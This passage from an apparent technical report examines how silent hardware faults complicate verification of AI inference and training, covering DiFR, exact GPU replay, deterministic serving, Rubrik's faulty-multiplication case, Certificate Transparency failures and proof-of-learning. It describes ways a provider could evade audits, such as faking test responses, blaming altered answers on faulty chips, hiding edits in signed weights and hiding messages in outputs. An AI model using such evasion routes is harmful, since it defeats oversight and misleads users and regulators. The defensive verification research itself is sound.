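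Nobody knows how many of those would be dangerous. None of the fault experiments tested whether a model still refuses harmful requests. The closest test measured whether models repeat common falsehoods, and the faults that Sun and colleagues inserted changed the average score on it by only 0.04 per cent. Yamamoto and Matsuura point out that nobody has tested bit flips in a shared cache that holds safety instructions. They also cite attacks in which bit flips made a model stop refusing. But attackers choose their targets, and a random fault is much more likely to spoil an answer than to produce a competent harmful one.

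Companies can also screen their devices for faults. At the rate Alibaba found in processors in service, about one in 29,000, only 0.03 per cent of model copies running on eight devices each would include a faulty one. Screening may not bring GPUs down to that rate as easily, since the manufacturer's tests detected only two of eight machines that ByteDance knew to be faulty. Screening before a safety test also cannot catch chips that become faulty later.

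The most direct remedy is to send every machine questions with known answers. Karvonen and colleagues describe a version in which a checker asks a service fixed questions and compares the replies with those of a trusted copy of the model. If a fault changes one answer in 100, about 300 questions give a 95 per cent chance of catching it. Testing 20,000 devices in groups of eight would therefore take 750,000 questions, less than 1 per cent of the daily load on a service that answers 100 million.

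Rarer faults take many more questions to detect. A fault that changes one answer in 10,000 requires about 30,000 questions per copy, or 75 million in all. The company would have to repeat the questions regularly and ask them while the machines are busy, because some faults appear only when a chip is hot. It would also have to compare the exact wording of the answers, since a faulty machine can get a normal score. But rounding sometimes changes the wording on healthy machines too, so a mismatch does not prove that a machine is faulty.

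## Checking a model's answers by running them again

A mismatch would be better evidence if the verifier knew how much rounding alone can change an answer. Researchers have proposed two ways to deal with this, both of which require the verifier to have the model's weights and run the model itself. DiFR (Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) measures how much the provider's words differ from the expected ones and accepts small differences. Cankaya's 2026 method reproduces the rounding exactly and allows no differences.

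Both methods are mainly meant to catch providers who cut costs or hide what their chips are doing. For example, a provider can save money by compressing each weight from 16 bits to 4 and still selling the result as the full model.

### How a shared seed leaves one expected word

Chatbots usually pick their words partly at random. In the earlier example, the model gave "Canberra" a score of 9.0 and "Sydney" 7.5. If these were the only two options, a typical setting would produce "Sydney" about 18 per cent of the time. A verifier who sees "Sydney" in an answer therefore can't conclude from that alone that something went wrong.

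DiFR removes this freedom with a shared seed, a number from which the provider and the verifier generate the same random numbers. A common way to pick a token is to add a random number to each token's score and take the highest total:

total = model's score + temperature × random number

The temperature is a setting that controls how much chance matters. Suppose it is 1, and the seed gives 0.2 for "Canberra" and 1.1 for "Sydney". The totals are 9.2 and 8.6, so an honest provider has to write "Canberra". DiFR then scores the token that the provider actually reported:

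DiFR score = highest total − total of the reported token

"Canberra" scores 0 and "Sydney" scores 0.6. Rounding changes the totals only slightly, so an honest provider normally reports a different token only when two totals are almost equal, in which case the score is close to zero. Many services also exclude very unlikely tokens. If the provider reports a token that the verifier's copy excludes, the score is infinite, and DiFR replaces it with a fixed maximum.

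The verifier feeds the prompt and the provider's whole answer into the model at once, which is often three to five times as fast as generating the answer again. As a result, a brief fault leaves very little trace. If a fault turns "Canberra" into "Sydney", the verifier calculates all the later words from a text that already contains "Sydney", so they match, and the answer has one high score among hundreds of zeros.

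### Setting the threshold from honest runs

Karvonen and colleagues report that over 98 per cent of tokens match between an honest provider and a verifier. The figure was about 99 per cent for the two smaller models they tested. For the largest, Qwen3-30B-A3B, it was 97 per cent when the provider used NVIDIA A100 GPUs and the verifier used newer H200s.

Cheating lowers the match rate only slightly. Models compressed to 4 bits still produced the expected token 92 or 93 per cent of the time, so a verifier has to combine the scores of many tokens. DiFR averages the scores over a batch and compares the average with a threshold. To set the threshold, the researchers ran the promised model honestly on both types of GPU, singly and in groups of four, and recorded how high the scores went.

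With 300 tokens of text, a batch from the compressed Qwen model scored higher than an honest batch more than 99.9 per cent of the time. Detection took more text when the researchers limited false alarms to 1 per cent of honest batches:

| What the provider changed | Tokens for near-perfect detection |
|---|---|
| Used the wrong seed | 100 |
| Compressed the weights to 4 bits | 1,000 |
| Compressed the KV cache to 8 bits | 10,000 |
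| Raised the temperature from 1.0 to 1.1 | Not detected with 10,000 |

When the provider and verifier used the same hardware and software, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect even the change in temperature. A false-alarm rate of 1 per cent is high for a serious accusation, since a verifier who checked 1,000 honest batches would flag about ten of them.

The threshold depends on which runs count as honest. When the researchers served the Qwen model with different software, from Hugging Face, its average score was 0.06, while the model compressed to 4 bits averaged 0.05. A threshold loose enough to accept the Hugging Face runs would also have accepted the compressed model, so the researchers left the Hugging Face runs out of their main results.

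The researchers also tried the method on five public services that offered Llama 3.1 8B, using about 500,000 tokens from each. They set the temperature to zero, which removes the randomness and the need for a shared seed. One service closely matched the full 16-bit model, and another resembled an 8-bit version, which is what it advertised. The other three differed more, but two of them used an older template for the text around each prompt, which probably explains much of the difference. A provider could easily cheat tests at temperature zero by running the full model only for those requests.

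### Why an average can miss a rare fault

Compression changes nearly every calculation a little, so its effects add up over a long text. A rare fault can change one token a lot but barely move the average. If a fault corrupts one token in a batch of 10,000 and the maximum score is 5, the batch's average rises by at most 0.0005. The average scores of honest A100 and H200 runs of the Qwen model differed by about 0.02, or 40 times as much.

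The maximum makes this worse. It stops a few strange tokens in an honest run from causing an alarm, but it also limits how much a severe fault can count.

Karvonen and colleagues simulated a similar problem, a software bug that picked one of the model's top two tokens at random for 1 per cent of tokens. The Qwen model's average score was lower with the bug than in an honest run on A100s, so the average could not reveal the bug. They then kept only the scores above roughly the 99.99th percentile of honest scores, set the rest to zero, and took the average again. With 10,000 tokens, this new average separated buggy batches from honest ones perfectly, probably because the bug often produced tokens that the verifier's copy of the model ruled out. Such tokens made up 0.31 per cent of the text with the bug, compared with about 0.11 per cent in honest runs on A100s.

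That bug affected about 100 tokens in every 10,000. A faulty chip might corrupt only one. Honest runs of the two smaller models already contained about five ruled-out tokens per 10,000, so one more would not stand out. DiFR is therefore much better suited to catching a provider who cheats all the time than to finding a rare fault.

A second version of DiFR compares a compressed fingerprint of the model's internal numbers. It detected 4-bit compression from two tokens. But it only confirms that the model could have processed the text, so a provider could produce an answer another way, run it through the real model afterwards and submit valid fingerprints.

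### Why most of the apparent nondeterminism disappears

A verifier who could predict the rounding would not need a threshold. Many engineers have assumed that prediction is impossible, but Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) shows that the unpredictable order in which the parts of a GPU finish their work rarely causes the rounding to vary. When the lab's engineers repeated the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU, every result was identical to the last bit.

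A model can give different answers to the same prompt even at temperature zero. Thinking Machines Lab asked a large Qwen model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at that setting and got 80 distinct answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

The answers varied mainly because the order of addition depends on the batch size, the number of requests the server is handling at once. A user cannot see how busy the server is, so the variation looks random. When the lab switched to software that adds in the same order for every batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical.

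Cankaya's experiments support this explanation. Only the size of the batch affected the results, not the content of other people's requests. Only one routine in these tests, used to unpack certain compressed weights, added numbers in an unpredictable order. A Qwen model compressed in one format gave varying results with this routine but identical results with an alternative called Marlin.

### What the provider has to record

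If the software avoids such routines, Cankaya found that a verifier can reproduce the numbers exactly from five pieces of information:

- the GPU model
- the exact weights, in the number format used for serving
- how the provider divided the work among GPUs, both for reading prompts and for writing answers
- the version of every piece of software, including any custom routines
- the batch size each time the model ran

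The first four rarely change while a service is running. The batch size changes constantly, but recording it takes only one whole number per token. Some servers read new prompts and write answers in the same batch, so they must also record the length of each text and whether they were reading or writing it. The verifier also needs the sampling settings, such as the seed and temperature, to reproduce the choice of words.

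The provider can save a hash of the last layer's output at the end of a long text instead of storing all the model's internal numbers, because nearly any earlier difference will have changed that output.

Exact checking can reveal changes that an approximate comparison cannot. When Cankaya replayed A100 calculations on an H100, the effect of a different batch size was no larger than the normal difference between the two GPUs. A provider could therefore have processed unreported requests in the same batch without failing the approximate comparison. Exact reproduction can catch this because the wrong batch size often changes the bits.

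### Predicting a GPU's bits on an ordinary processor

A verifier without the provider's type of GPU can use Cankaya's program, which has to reproduce three things.

**Addition inside the chip.** An A100's matrix circuits add eight products to a running total in one operation. They line up the digits with those of the largest number, keep 26 bits and cut off the rest. Suppose a similar circuit kept four decimal digits and had to add 1,234, 0.9 and 0.9. Each 0.9 would lose all its digits when lined up with 1,234, so the circuit would return 1,234 instead of 1,235.8. The program has a profile for each of four GPU generations.

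GPUs calculate exponentials, reciprocals and square roots with fast approximations that differ slightly from the correctly rounded answers. Cankaya ran the GPU's exponential function on every possible 32-bit input and saved the results in a 4-gigabyte table, where the program looks them up.

A large matrix multiplication consists of many small ones, and the order in which NVIDIA's library combines them depends on the size of the matrices. Cankaya found no obvious pattern in these orders and catalogued them instead.

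In one test, the program predicted 71 million intermediate values from an attention block with every bit correct. It also reproduced a run through all 36 layers of a small Qwen model. It failed on some short prompts on the H100. With a 100-token prompt, 38 per cent of the values in one operation did not match, because NVIDIA's library had switched to a proprietary routine that the program does not reproduce. The program does not yet support the mixture-of-experts design, which most of the largest models use.

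Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026) independently reached a similar result in *Hawkeye*. They sent carefully chosen numbers through three generations of NVIDIA GPUs to learn how each rounds and orders its additions. They could then use an ordinary processor to reproduce every matrix multiplication they tested. *Hawkeye* covers only matrix multiplication, but that is most of the computation in running a model.

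Software can also make different GPUs produce the same results. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) presents multiplication routines whose results were bit-for-bit identical on three generations of NVIDIA GPUs.

Imitating a GPU is slow, but a verifier can check a small random sample. If a provider misreports a share *p* of its records and the verifier checks *k* of them, the chance of finding at least one false record is:

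1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

With 3,200 checks, a verifier has a 96 per cent chance of catching a provider who misreports one record in 1,000. Cankaya's estimates imply that running these checks every day for a large model would take at least 30 server processors. The 96 per cent figure assumes that honest records never fail the check, which is not true if some of the provider's chips are faulty.

### What repeatable serving software costs

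Some serving software now adds numbers in the same order for every batch size, so the provider no longer needs to record the batch size. This used to slow down small batches considerably. A GPU normally speeds up a small batch by splitting each long sum among many of its processing units, but some of those units may sit idle if the software has to add in the same order as it would for a large batch.

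Thinking Machines Lab generated 1,000 short answers with a small Qwen model in 26 seconds using the standard software, 55 seconds using the first repeatable version and 42 seconds after one improvement. The lab had not tried hard to optimise the repeatable version, and its repeatable matrix multiplication alone was only about 20 per cent slower than standard matrix multiplication. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34 per cent for a repeatable mode in the serving program SGLang.

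*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese company DeepSeek's report on its model family, describes an approach with much less overhead. DeepSeek wrote two attention routines. One handles each text on a single processing unit and works well when the GPU is full. The other spreads a text over several units and is used when only a few texts are left. Both add the numbers in the same order, so their results are identical. DeepSeek calls the added overhead when generating answers negligible and says that its matrix multiplication matches or beats the usual method in most major cases. It gives no overall percentage, but its models show that repeatable serving is practical at large scale.

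Repeatable software also has a disadvantage for verifiers. If the batch size no longer affects the output, a verifier cannot use the output to detect unreported requests. Cankaya suggests that a provider could agree, or be required, to use software whose rounding reveals the batch size.

### Mismatches from settings that nobody recorded

A repeatable mode does not always give repeatable results. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) tested the repeatable modes of vLLM and SGLang on two models. They changed things that should not affect the results, such as the batch size, how the server divided up a long prompt and whether it reused cached text, and compared the scores for every possible next token bit by bit. On Llama 3.1 8B, vLLM's mode matched in all 784 comparisons. On Gemma 3 4B, the two programs' modes matched in 209 to 447 of the 784, depending on the settings.

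One cause was that the software could use different arithmetic for reading text than for writing it. A verifier who saves time by reading the provider's whole answer at once, as in DiFR, may therefore fail to reproduce the exact bits even when everyone is honest. To be safe, the verifier has to process the answer one token at a time, as the provider did.

Qin and colleagues built their own serving program and used computer-checked proofs to show that these changes cannot affect its results. The program passed all 5,488 comparisons on seven models. It generates text 1.4 to 3.2 times as fast as vLLM's repeatable modes but is slower than the standard software. It currently runs on only one GPU.

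Differences can also arise before a model runs. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) compares compressed model files made on two common types of processor. With default settings, three of the four compression formats produced different files from the same original weights. The cause was a compiler setting that decides whether the processor rounds once or twice when it multiplies and then adds. Suppose a processor keeps two digits and calculates 1.3 × 1.7 − 2.2. If it rounds after the multiplication, 2.21 becomes 2.2 and the answer is 0. If it rounds only at the end, the answer is 0.01. Fixing that setting made all four pairs of files identical.

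Some mismatches remain unexplained. In the experiments for *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), a paper on cryptographic proofs of AI calculations, four of 20 repeated GPU runs of the same model on the same input gave different tokens. *Seal, Then Sample* attributes this to the order of operations but does not identify the routine responsible. Until someone does, a faulty GPU is another possible explanation.

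### An illustrative count of honest mismatches

If a verifier has accounted for all the rounding, a mismatch means that a chip was faulty, someone failed to record a setting, or the provider cheated. The same ambiguity arises when a verifier replays part of a training run or when data fails an integrity check. A missing setting is usually the easiest cause to identify, because it tends to produce many mismatches that disappear once the verifier corrects it.

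An illustrative example shows how often faults alone would cause a mismatch. Suppose one device in 1,000 is faulty, each faulty device gets 1 per cent of its answers wrong, and the verifier checks 100,000 answers spread evenly over all the devices. The expected number of honest mismatches is:

100,000 × 0.001 × 0.01 = 1

A provider who cheats on 1 per cent of answers would cause about 1,000 mismatches, which nobody could mistake for faulty hardware. Suppose the verifier investigates whenever there are at least five. If the mismatches occur independently, the chances are:

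| Share of answers with cheating | Expected mismatches, including one from faults | Chance of five or more |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.4% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 2 | 5% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 11 | 98% |
| 1 in 100 | 1,001 | practically 100% |

Someone who alters one answer in 100,000 would therefore usually go undetected. On a service that gives 100 million answers a day, that is 1,000 altered answers daily.

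Checking more answers helps only if the verifier knows the normal fault rate. With 10 million checks, faults would cause about 100 mismatches, and cheating at the same rate would add another 100. But if the true fault rate were twice the verifier's estimate, an honest provider would also have about 200 mismatches. Alibaba's fault rates varied more than a hundredfold between processor designs, so a verifier could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

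The rate of mismatches from honest operators also depends on what the verifier compares. A fault can change the model's internal numbers, and so their hash, without changing any word of the output. Comparing hashes would therefore reveal more of these mismatches than comparing text.

A provider that cheated this rarely would save almost nothing. In their paper on *IMMACULATE*, an auditing system for commercial AI services, Guo, Qu and colleagues (2026) assume that a profit-seeking provider would cheat on at least 10 per cent of requests. In their example, a test that detects only 1 per cent of the bad answers has a 95 per cent chance of catching such a provider within 3,000 requests. The example also assumes no false alarms. At the fault rate above, hardware faults would cause only 0.03 mismatches on average in 3,000 requests, so this assumption matters little when cheating is common.

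The harm is greater if the provider has other motives. Cankaya is concerned with governments that have agreed to limit AI development and may want to hide messages in a model's output. Someone smuggling out information or manipulating the answers to a few chosen users might need to alter only a handful of answers a day.

### Telling a faulty device from a cheating provider

The verifier's devices can also be faulty. If they fail as often as the provider's, the expected number of honest mismatches in the example rises from one to two. The verifier can check for this with little extra computation by repeating only the answers that did not match, on a second device or with a program like Cankaya's. If the second result agrees with the provider's, the verifier's first device was probably at fault.

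If the verifier's two results agree, the error came from the provider's side. The verifier then needs to find out which of the provider's devices produced the answer. Cankaya's list does not include the device's identity, because healthy GPUs of the same model produce the same bits, but a verifier who wants to recognise faults has to ask for it.

Suppose the provider in the example has 1,000 devices, one of them faulty, and the verifier checks 100,000 answers a month. After ten months, the faulty device would have caused about ten mismatches. Cheating at the same rate, spread randomly over the devices, would also cause about ten, but usually on ten different devices.

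The verifier can shorten the wait by checking another 1,000 answers from the same device after the first mismatch. If the device gets 1 per cent of its answers wrong, about ten of these won't match, and the chance that all 1,000 will match is less than one in 20,000. So if they all match, the device is very unlikely to have a fault of this kind.

A clean result still does not prove that the provider cheated. The fault could be much rarer than 1 per cent, or appear only when the chip is hot or busy, so the extra answers should come from normal work under similar conditions. The error could also have been transient, although every fault AEGIS detected at ByteDance came back. One unexplained mismatch is therefore weak evidence of cheating, but the evidence gets stronger if the provider's mismatches keep leading to apparently healthy devices.

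When a large model runs on eight devices at once, a mismatch shows only which group has a fault, not which device. Engineers can find the device by moving the devices into different groups and seeing which one the errors follow, or by comparing intermediate results, as SDCHunter does.

A dishonest provider could also misuse these records by filling in the device number after learning which answers the verifier will check, then blaming every altered answer on a chip it knows to be faulty. It could also keep such a chip in service and send the altered answers through it. The verifier should therefore require a hash of the provider's device records before choosing its sample. The provider should also have to remove a device as soon as anyone confirms a fault, so that it cannot blame later mismatches on that device.

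## A faulty cloud processor that made intact data look tampered with

A provider's device records help a verifier only if nobody can change them unnoticed. Software usually protects records with a hash or an authenticity tag, a fingerprint that only someone with a secret key can calculate. If a faulty chip gets either calculation wrong, an untouched record fails its check just as an altered one would. This happened at Rubrik, a company that stores backups for other businesses. Rubrik's *When a CPU Instruction Lies* (2026) reports that the company's engineers needed more than a year to find the cause.

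### A year of searching for a software bug

Around April 2024, Rubrik found that it could not decrypt a small share of its encrypted data. The software reported "message authentication failed", which means the data did not match its authentication tag. The errors affected stored data and some of the keys that encrypt other data. Separate parts of the software handled the stored data and the keys, so the engineers suspected something that both parts used.

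They read the code for storage and key management line by line, looked for threads that might change the same data at the same time, and wrote new tests. They improved the software along the way, but nothing they found could explain the failures.

The engineers then added two checks to the software customers were using. Immediately after encrypting a key, the program decrypted it. It then saved the encrypted key, read it back and decrypted that copy. If only the second check failed, that would mean the fault was in the storage system. About two months later both checks failed, so the error had occurred before the key reached storage.

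The first check might have missed a core like Google's, which could decrypt its own faulty output. Rubrik calls its fault deterministic, but a fault that repeated exactly would normally also have passed the check. Rubrik's fault was therefore probably intermittent, or the two calculations ran on different cores.

The new checks also recorded where each failure happened. All the failures in a given period came from one cloud machine, regardless of the software or data. These were virtual machines, which a cloud provider creates and deletes on its physical servers, so one faulty processor could have run several of them. Twice, the provider removed the suspect machine before Rubrik could examine it. In mid-2025, the engineers found one that was still running. An AI company that rents its chips from a cloud provider could lose the best evidence of an accidental hardware fault in the same way.

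### One wrong bit in a multiplication

A small test program reproduced the error on the suspect machine after millions of encryptions, but only when it used the processor's special encryption instructions. A program written in another language with a different encryption library also failed, so a bug in one library could not be the cause.

Rubrik encrypts data with AES-GCM, which encrypts the data in one operation and calculates the tag in another. The engineers ran the encryption alone billions of times without an error, but the tag calculation failed within a few million runs. They then wrote a short program that used only the multiplication instruction the tag depends on. After about 19.7 million multiplications, one byte of the 128-bit product was 10101011 instead of 10101010, and the rest was correct.

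Standard stress tests had missed the fault because they don't use this instruction in the way that triggers it. Another machine with the same processor model worked correctly, which makes a design flaw unlikely. The cloud provider, Microsoft Azure, could not find a definite cause, but it worked on the hardware and Rubrik has not seen the error since.

### How an authenticity tag works

AES-GCM divides the encrypted data into blocks and treats each block as a number. It multiplies the first block by a secret number H, adds the second block, multiplies the result by H again, and so on. At the end it adds another secret number, the mask, which is different for each message. Leaving out some details, the tag for two blocks is:

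tag = (first block × H + second block) × H + mask

Suppose the blocks are 12 and 7, H is 13, the mask is 30, and the tag keeps only the last two digits. The calculation is:

- 12 × 13 = 156
- 156 + 7 = 163
- 163 × 13 = 2,119
- 2,119 + 30 = 2,149, so the tag is 49

If someone changes the second block from 7 to 8, the tag should be 62, but they cannot work that out without the secret numbers. The recipient, who has the key, repeats the calculation, gets 62 instead of 49 and rejects the data.

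Now suppose that nobody changes the data, but a faulty processor calculates 12 × 13 as 157. The final tag is again 62, the same as for the altered data. The recipient calculates 49 and rejects a genuine message. The recipient cannot tell from the mismatch whether the data, the tag or their own calculation is wrong.

The real method uses carry-less multiplication, which is long multiplication in binary without carrying. For example, 3 × 3 is 11 × 11 in binary, and adding the rows 11 and 110 gives 1001 (9) with carrying but 101 (5) without it. Rubrik called its extra bit a "ghost carry" because this kind of multiplication has no carries.

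### Why Rubrik needed a second check to recover the data

Since only the tags were wrong, Rubrik could recover the data by decrypting it and ignoring the tags. On its own, this would have been unsafe, because AES-GCM encrypts by combining each bit of the data with a secret bit, so flipping a bit in the encrypted data flips the same bit in the decrypted data. In the usual code for text, one flipped bit turns the character 1 into a 9, so an attacker who knew where an amount was stored could turn 100 into 900 without the key.

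Rubrik therefore compared the decrypted data with other fingerprints it had stored, including SHA-256 hashes. SHA-256 does not use carry-less multiplication, so the same defect was unlikely to have spoiled both checks. The company also relied on manual checks and on storage that does not allow changes to saved data. The storage matters because SHA-256 uses no secret key, so if someone could replace both the data and its hash, the altered data would pass the check.

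An AI company could prepare for such a fault by having a different machine calculate a second fingerprint of each record and giving that fingerprint to an outsider. It would have to do this before any dispute, because a fingerprint made afterwards proves only what the record contained when the fingerprint was made.

### What a fault does to a chain of hashes

Many tamper-evident logs link their entries, with each entry containing the hash of the previous one. A company might record its computing jobs like this, with the hashes shortened to four characters:

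| Entry | Content | Hash of the previous entry |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Job A used 256 GPUs | none |
| 2 | Job B used 512 GPUs | 7c1e |
| 3 | Job C used 128 GPUs | 94d0 |

If someone later changes 512 to 64 in entry 2, that entry's hash no longer matches the 94d0 in entry 3. Updating entry 3 to match changes its hash too, so the forger has to rewrite every later entry. An outsider who has kept a recent hash will notice that it no longer matches.

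A silent fault can affect such a log at three points:

| When the fault occurs | What the log contains | Result of a later check |
|---|---|---|
| Before hashing | Job B used 640 GPUs, with a matching hash | Passes everywhere |
| During hashing | Job B used 512 GPUs, with a wrong hash | Fails on every healthy machine |
| During checking | Job B used 512 GPUs, with the right hash | Fails only on the faulty machine |

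In the first case, one flipped bit turns 512 into 640 before the software calculates the hash. The log then contains the wrong number with a matching hash, so a second machine can catch the error only if it gets the number independently, for example by counting the GPUs itself or, for a training record, by repeating the training step.

A fault during hashing breaks one link. The later links still match, because each new hash covers whatever the previous entry contains, including a wrong hash. Altering entry 2 and leaving the rest alone would also break exactly one link. A second machine can catch the fault by recalculating the hash before the company publishes it. After that, it can only confirm the mismatch, and the company needs an independent copy of the entry to show that nobody changed it.

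A fault during checking is the easiest to resolve, because a second machine finds that the hash matches.

### A public log ruined by one flipped bit

Websites use certificates to prove their identity to browsers. A system called Certificate Transparency records these certificates in public logs so website owners can spot false ones. Each log hashes its entries, then combines the hashes in pairs until one root hash remains. The operator signs the root hash, and anyone can download the entries and recalculate it.

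On 30 June 2021, a monitoring service run by Andrew Ayer got a different root hash from the one signed for a log called Yeti 2022. Ayer (2021), in *How Certificate Transparency Logs Fail and Why It's OK*, traced the difference to one of more than 65 million entries. Ayer calculated the entry's correct hash and flipped each bit of that hash in turn. One of the resulting hashes was in the log, with a first byte of 10110110 instead of 10110111.

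A hash only one bit away from the correct one is strong evidence that nobody had swapped the certificate. Any change to a certificate alters about half of the 256 bits in its hash, so a different certificate would practically never produce such a close match. But a hardware error leaves this evidence only if it flips a bit in the finished hash. If the error happens early in the calculation, the remaining steps spread it through the hash, and the result looks like the hash of altered data.

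The operator, DigiCert, could not repair the log. Correcting the hash would have changed a root hash that DigiCert had already signed and published. Keeping the wrong hash would have required a certificate that matched it, which nobody can feasibly construct. Andrew Ayer contrasted this, in a message to the logs' mailing list, with an earlier failure in which the signed hashes were right and the operator only had to correct the entries it was sending out.

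Chrome retired the log even though its announcement, *Retiring DigiCert Yeti2022 Log in Chrome* (O'Brien, 2021), stated that there was no evidence of any fault by DigiCert. Web users noticed nothing, because browsers required each certificate to have receipts from several logs. A certificate valid for 180 days needed two receipts and one valid for three years needed five, because a log is more likely to fail over a longer period. An AI company could likewise keep its records in several logs on separate machines, so that one fault would not leave it without a valid record.

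In *Learning from Certificate Transparency Log Failures*, Ayer counted 23 log failures between 2016 and 2025 and attributed two to cosmic rays, one to a security compromise, and most of the others to poor software design or operator mistakes. According to the Transparency.dev Summit, where Ayer presented these figures, checks intended to catch malicious logs have in practice caught innocent mistakes. An AI company hiding a training run would have a stronger motive to cheat than most log operators, so this record is weak evidence of how often a mismatch in an AI audit would be innocent.

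### When the machine doing the checking is faulty

At Alibaba, an application kept reporting that users' data did not match its checksums, which are simple fingerprints for catching accidental errors. After weeks of investigation, Wang and colleagues found that one processor sometimes miscalculated the checksums. In similar cases, applications treated the data as corrupt and kept requesting it, which slowed the service. Some checksum methods are especially vulnerable to these faults because they rely heavily on vector instructions, which process several numbers at once. Vector instructions were among the features that most often failed on Alibaba's faulty chips.

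A faulty checker can also accept something it should reject. In *DROIDCCT*, Moghimi, Mihai and colleagues (2026) had about 600 million Android devices encrypt data and create and check digital signatures, then repeated the work on Google's computers. Most of the failures came from software bugs. Apart from those, the devices rejected a valid signature about once in 25 million attempts. In about 213 billion tests of one common type of signature, the devices accepted 523 invalid ones. Moghimi and colleagues suspect hardware faults, partly because nearly all the wrong acceptances not explained by a known bug happened on cheap devices.

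Wrongly accepted signatures are rarer than wrongly rejected ones but harder to find. A verifier who repeats only the failed checks will clear an honest provider whose record was wrongly rejected, but will miss bad records that passed. Catching those requires repeating some of the successful checks on a second machine.

The same problem can arise when a computer starts. Many servers check a signature on their system software before running it, so that nobody can secretly replace it. A faulty core could reject the genuine software or, less likely, accept a modified version. *BootRIST* (Luo, Deng and colleagues) proposes testing all the cores during start-up. Each core runs the same random instructions, and the computer compares hashes of the results. It then switches off any core whose hash differs from the majority's.

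On a server with 96 cores, a test of 100,000 instructions took about 19 seconds, compared with a normal start-up time of 163 seconds. But Luo and colleagues tried the method only on simulated faults. A core that fails only rarely or when hot could pass, and the vote would miss a defect that gives every core the same wrong result. The test also runs after the computer has begun loading its operating system, so an untested core may already have checked the first signatures.

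### How small a change to a signed model can hide

Developers also sign the files that contain an AI model's weights. Users often run a compressed version made by someone else, which the developer's signature does not cover. A verifier can repeat the compression on the signed weights, but compiler settings can make the result slightly different. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* also measures how much tampering these harmless differences could hide.

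The experiments used a 4-bit version of a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters. Changing one compiler setting altered 0.22 per cent of the weights, typically by about 1.4 per cent of the standard deviation of nearby weights. Someone editing the file directly has to move a weight to another value that its 4-bit code allows, which typically changed it by about 27 per cent of the standard deviation, roughly 20 times as much. The researchers therefore counted the weights that had changed by more than 10 per cent of the standard deviation.

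How many random edits could escape this test depended on what the verifier knew:

| What the verifier knows about the original build | Edits that could stay hidden |
|---|---|
| Enough to repeat it exactly | None |
| The settings, but cannot repeat the build | About 200,000 |
| Not which of the tested settings applied | About 2 million |

Two million is just under 0.2 per cent of the weights in this format. Deliberately chosen edits were harder to detect. The researchers made the model complete "the opposite of hot is" with "hot" by slightly changing the numbers that represent a single word. Every change was too small for the test to count. The method worked on two of the three prompts they tried.

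The safer approach is to rebuild the file exactly and compare hashes. The compiler setting that makes this possible had no measurable effect on the model's quality. But none of 198 popular collections of compressed models recorded the full build settings. Checking a random sample of the file would take less work than rebuilding it, but sampling works poorly when changes are rare. If 100 of a model's 27 million blocks of weights are wrong, a verifier has to check about 810,000 blocks for a 95 per cent chance of finding one. If only one block is wrong, the verifier has to check 95 per cent of the file for the same chance.

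According to the study, exact rebuilding means that "a hash mismatch implies tampering, with no false positives". This is true only if both machines calculate correctly. A silent fault during compression could change a single weight and make an honest publisher fail the check. A third rebuild could show which file was wrong.

If the published file is wrong, the verifier can check which weights differ. An accidental fault is unlikely to affect only the weights that change one particular answer. But people can cause memory and processor faults on purpose, as *V0LTpwn* (2019) demonstrated during an authenticity check, so proving that a fault occurred does not rule out tampering.

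## Auditing a training run from its saved records

A hash can show that a developer has not changed a record since making it, but not that the record was accurate. For a training run, a verifier can test the record by repeating some of the work. Training suits this because developers already save checkpoints so they can restart after a crash. If the developer hands over hashes of the checkpoints and the training data early on, the verifier can later choose two checkpoints, train from the first and check whether the result matches the second.

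A single silent fault can make an honestly reported stretch of training fail this test. How often that happens depends on how much training the verifier repeats and on what counts as a match.

### Proof-of-learning

The basic method comes from *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021), which describes two uses for it. The owner of a stolen model could prove having trained it, and a company that distributes parts of a training job to other computers could check that they did the work properly. For the second use, Jia and colleagues list both hardware failure and sabotage as reasons for bad results. Their check treats the two alike, which is fine for a company that only wants to discard bad work, but a verifier enforcing a law or treaty needs to know which one occurred.

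The developer saves the weights every so many steps, along with the training settings, a list of the examples used in each step and hashes of those examples. The developer then signs the record and timestamps or publishes it. To check a stretch, the verifier loads one saved set of weights, repeats the steps and compares the result with the next saved set:

distance between repeated and saved weights ≤ δ

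The tolerance δ allows for differences in hardware and software. Jia and colleagues suggest measuring those differences in advance, or using the average size of a few single training updates as a rule of thumb.

The verifier also tests whether the initial weights look random. Otherwise a thief could train a stolen model for a few more steps and claim that the stolen weights were an extremely lucky random start. A developer who started from an existing model must also supply that model's training record.

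To save work, the verifier repeats only the stretches of training in which the weights changed most, because a forged record is likely to contain a sudden large change in the weights. A severe hardware fault can also cause such a change, so this rule would select honest stretches with severe faults more often than random selection would.

Jia and colleagues argued that forging a record takes at least as much computation as training the model. Later papers, including *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022), found ways around the check. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, trace the weakness partly to the check's tolerance for differences caused by nondeterminism, which a forger can exploit.

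### Shavit's plan for large training runs

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, adapted the idea for governments that want to enforce rules on large training runs, including each other's. This problem is harder because a thief has only the finished model, while a developer who breaks a rule knows the true history of the run and may be willing to spend more than the original cost of training to invent a false one.

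The plan therefore starts with software built into each chip. At random moments, about once every ten days in Shavit's example, this software pauses the chip, copies the part of the model in its memory and stores a hash of the copy where the developer cannot change it. Inspectors later examine a random sample of chips. For every hash they find, the developer has to produce a training record that leads to exactly the hashed weights.

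The developer also commits to the settings and the order of the training data before the run starts. Nobody knows yet which weights the chips will capture, so it is hard to prepare a false history that leads to them. This is harder to do for reinforcement learning, because the model generates some of the training data during the run.

Developers will not want to show their weights and data to a rival government. Shavit proposes a cluster that both sides trust, with no outside connection. It checks the developer's files against the earlier hashes, reruns the chosen stretches of training and reports only whether the record passed or failed.

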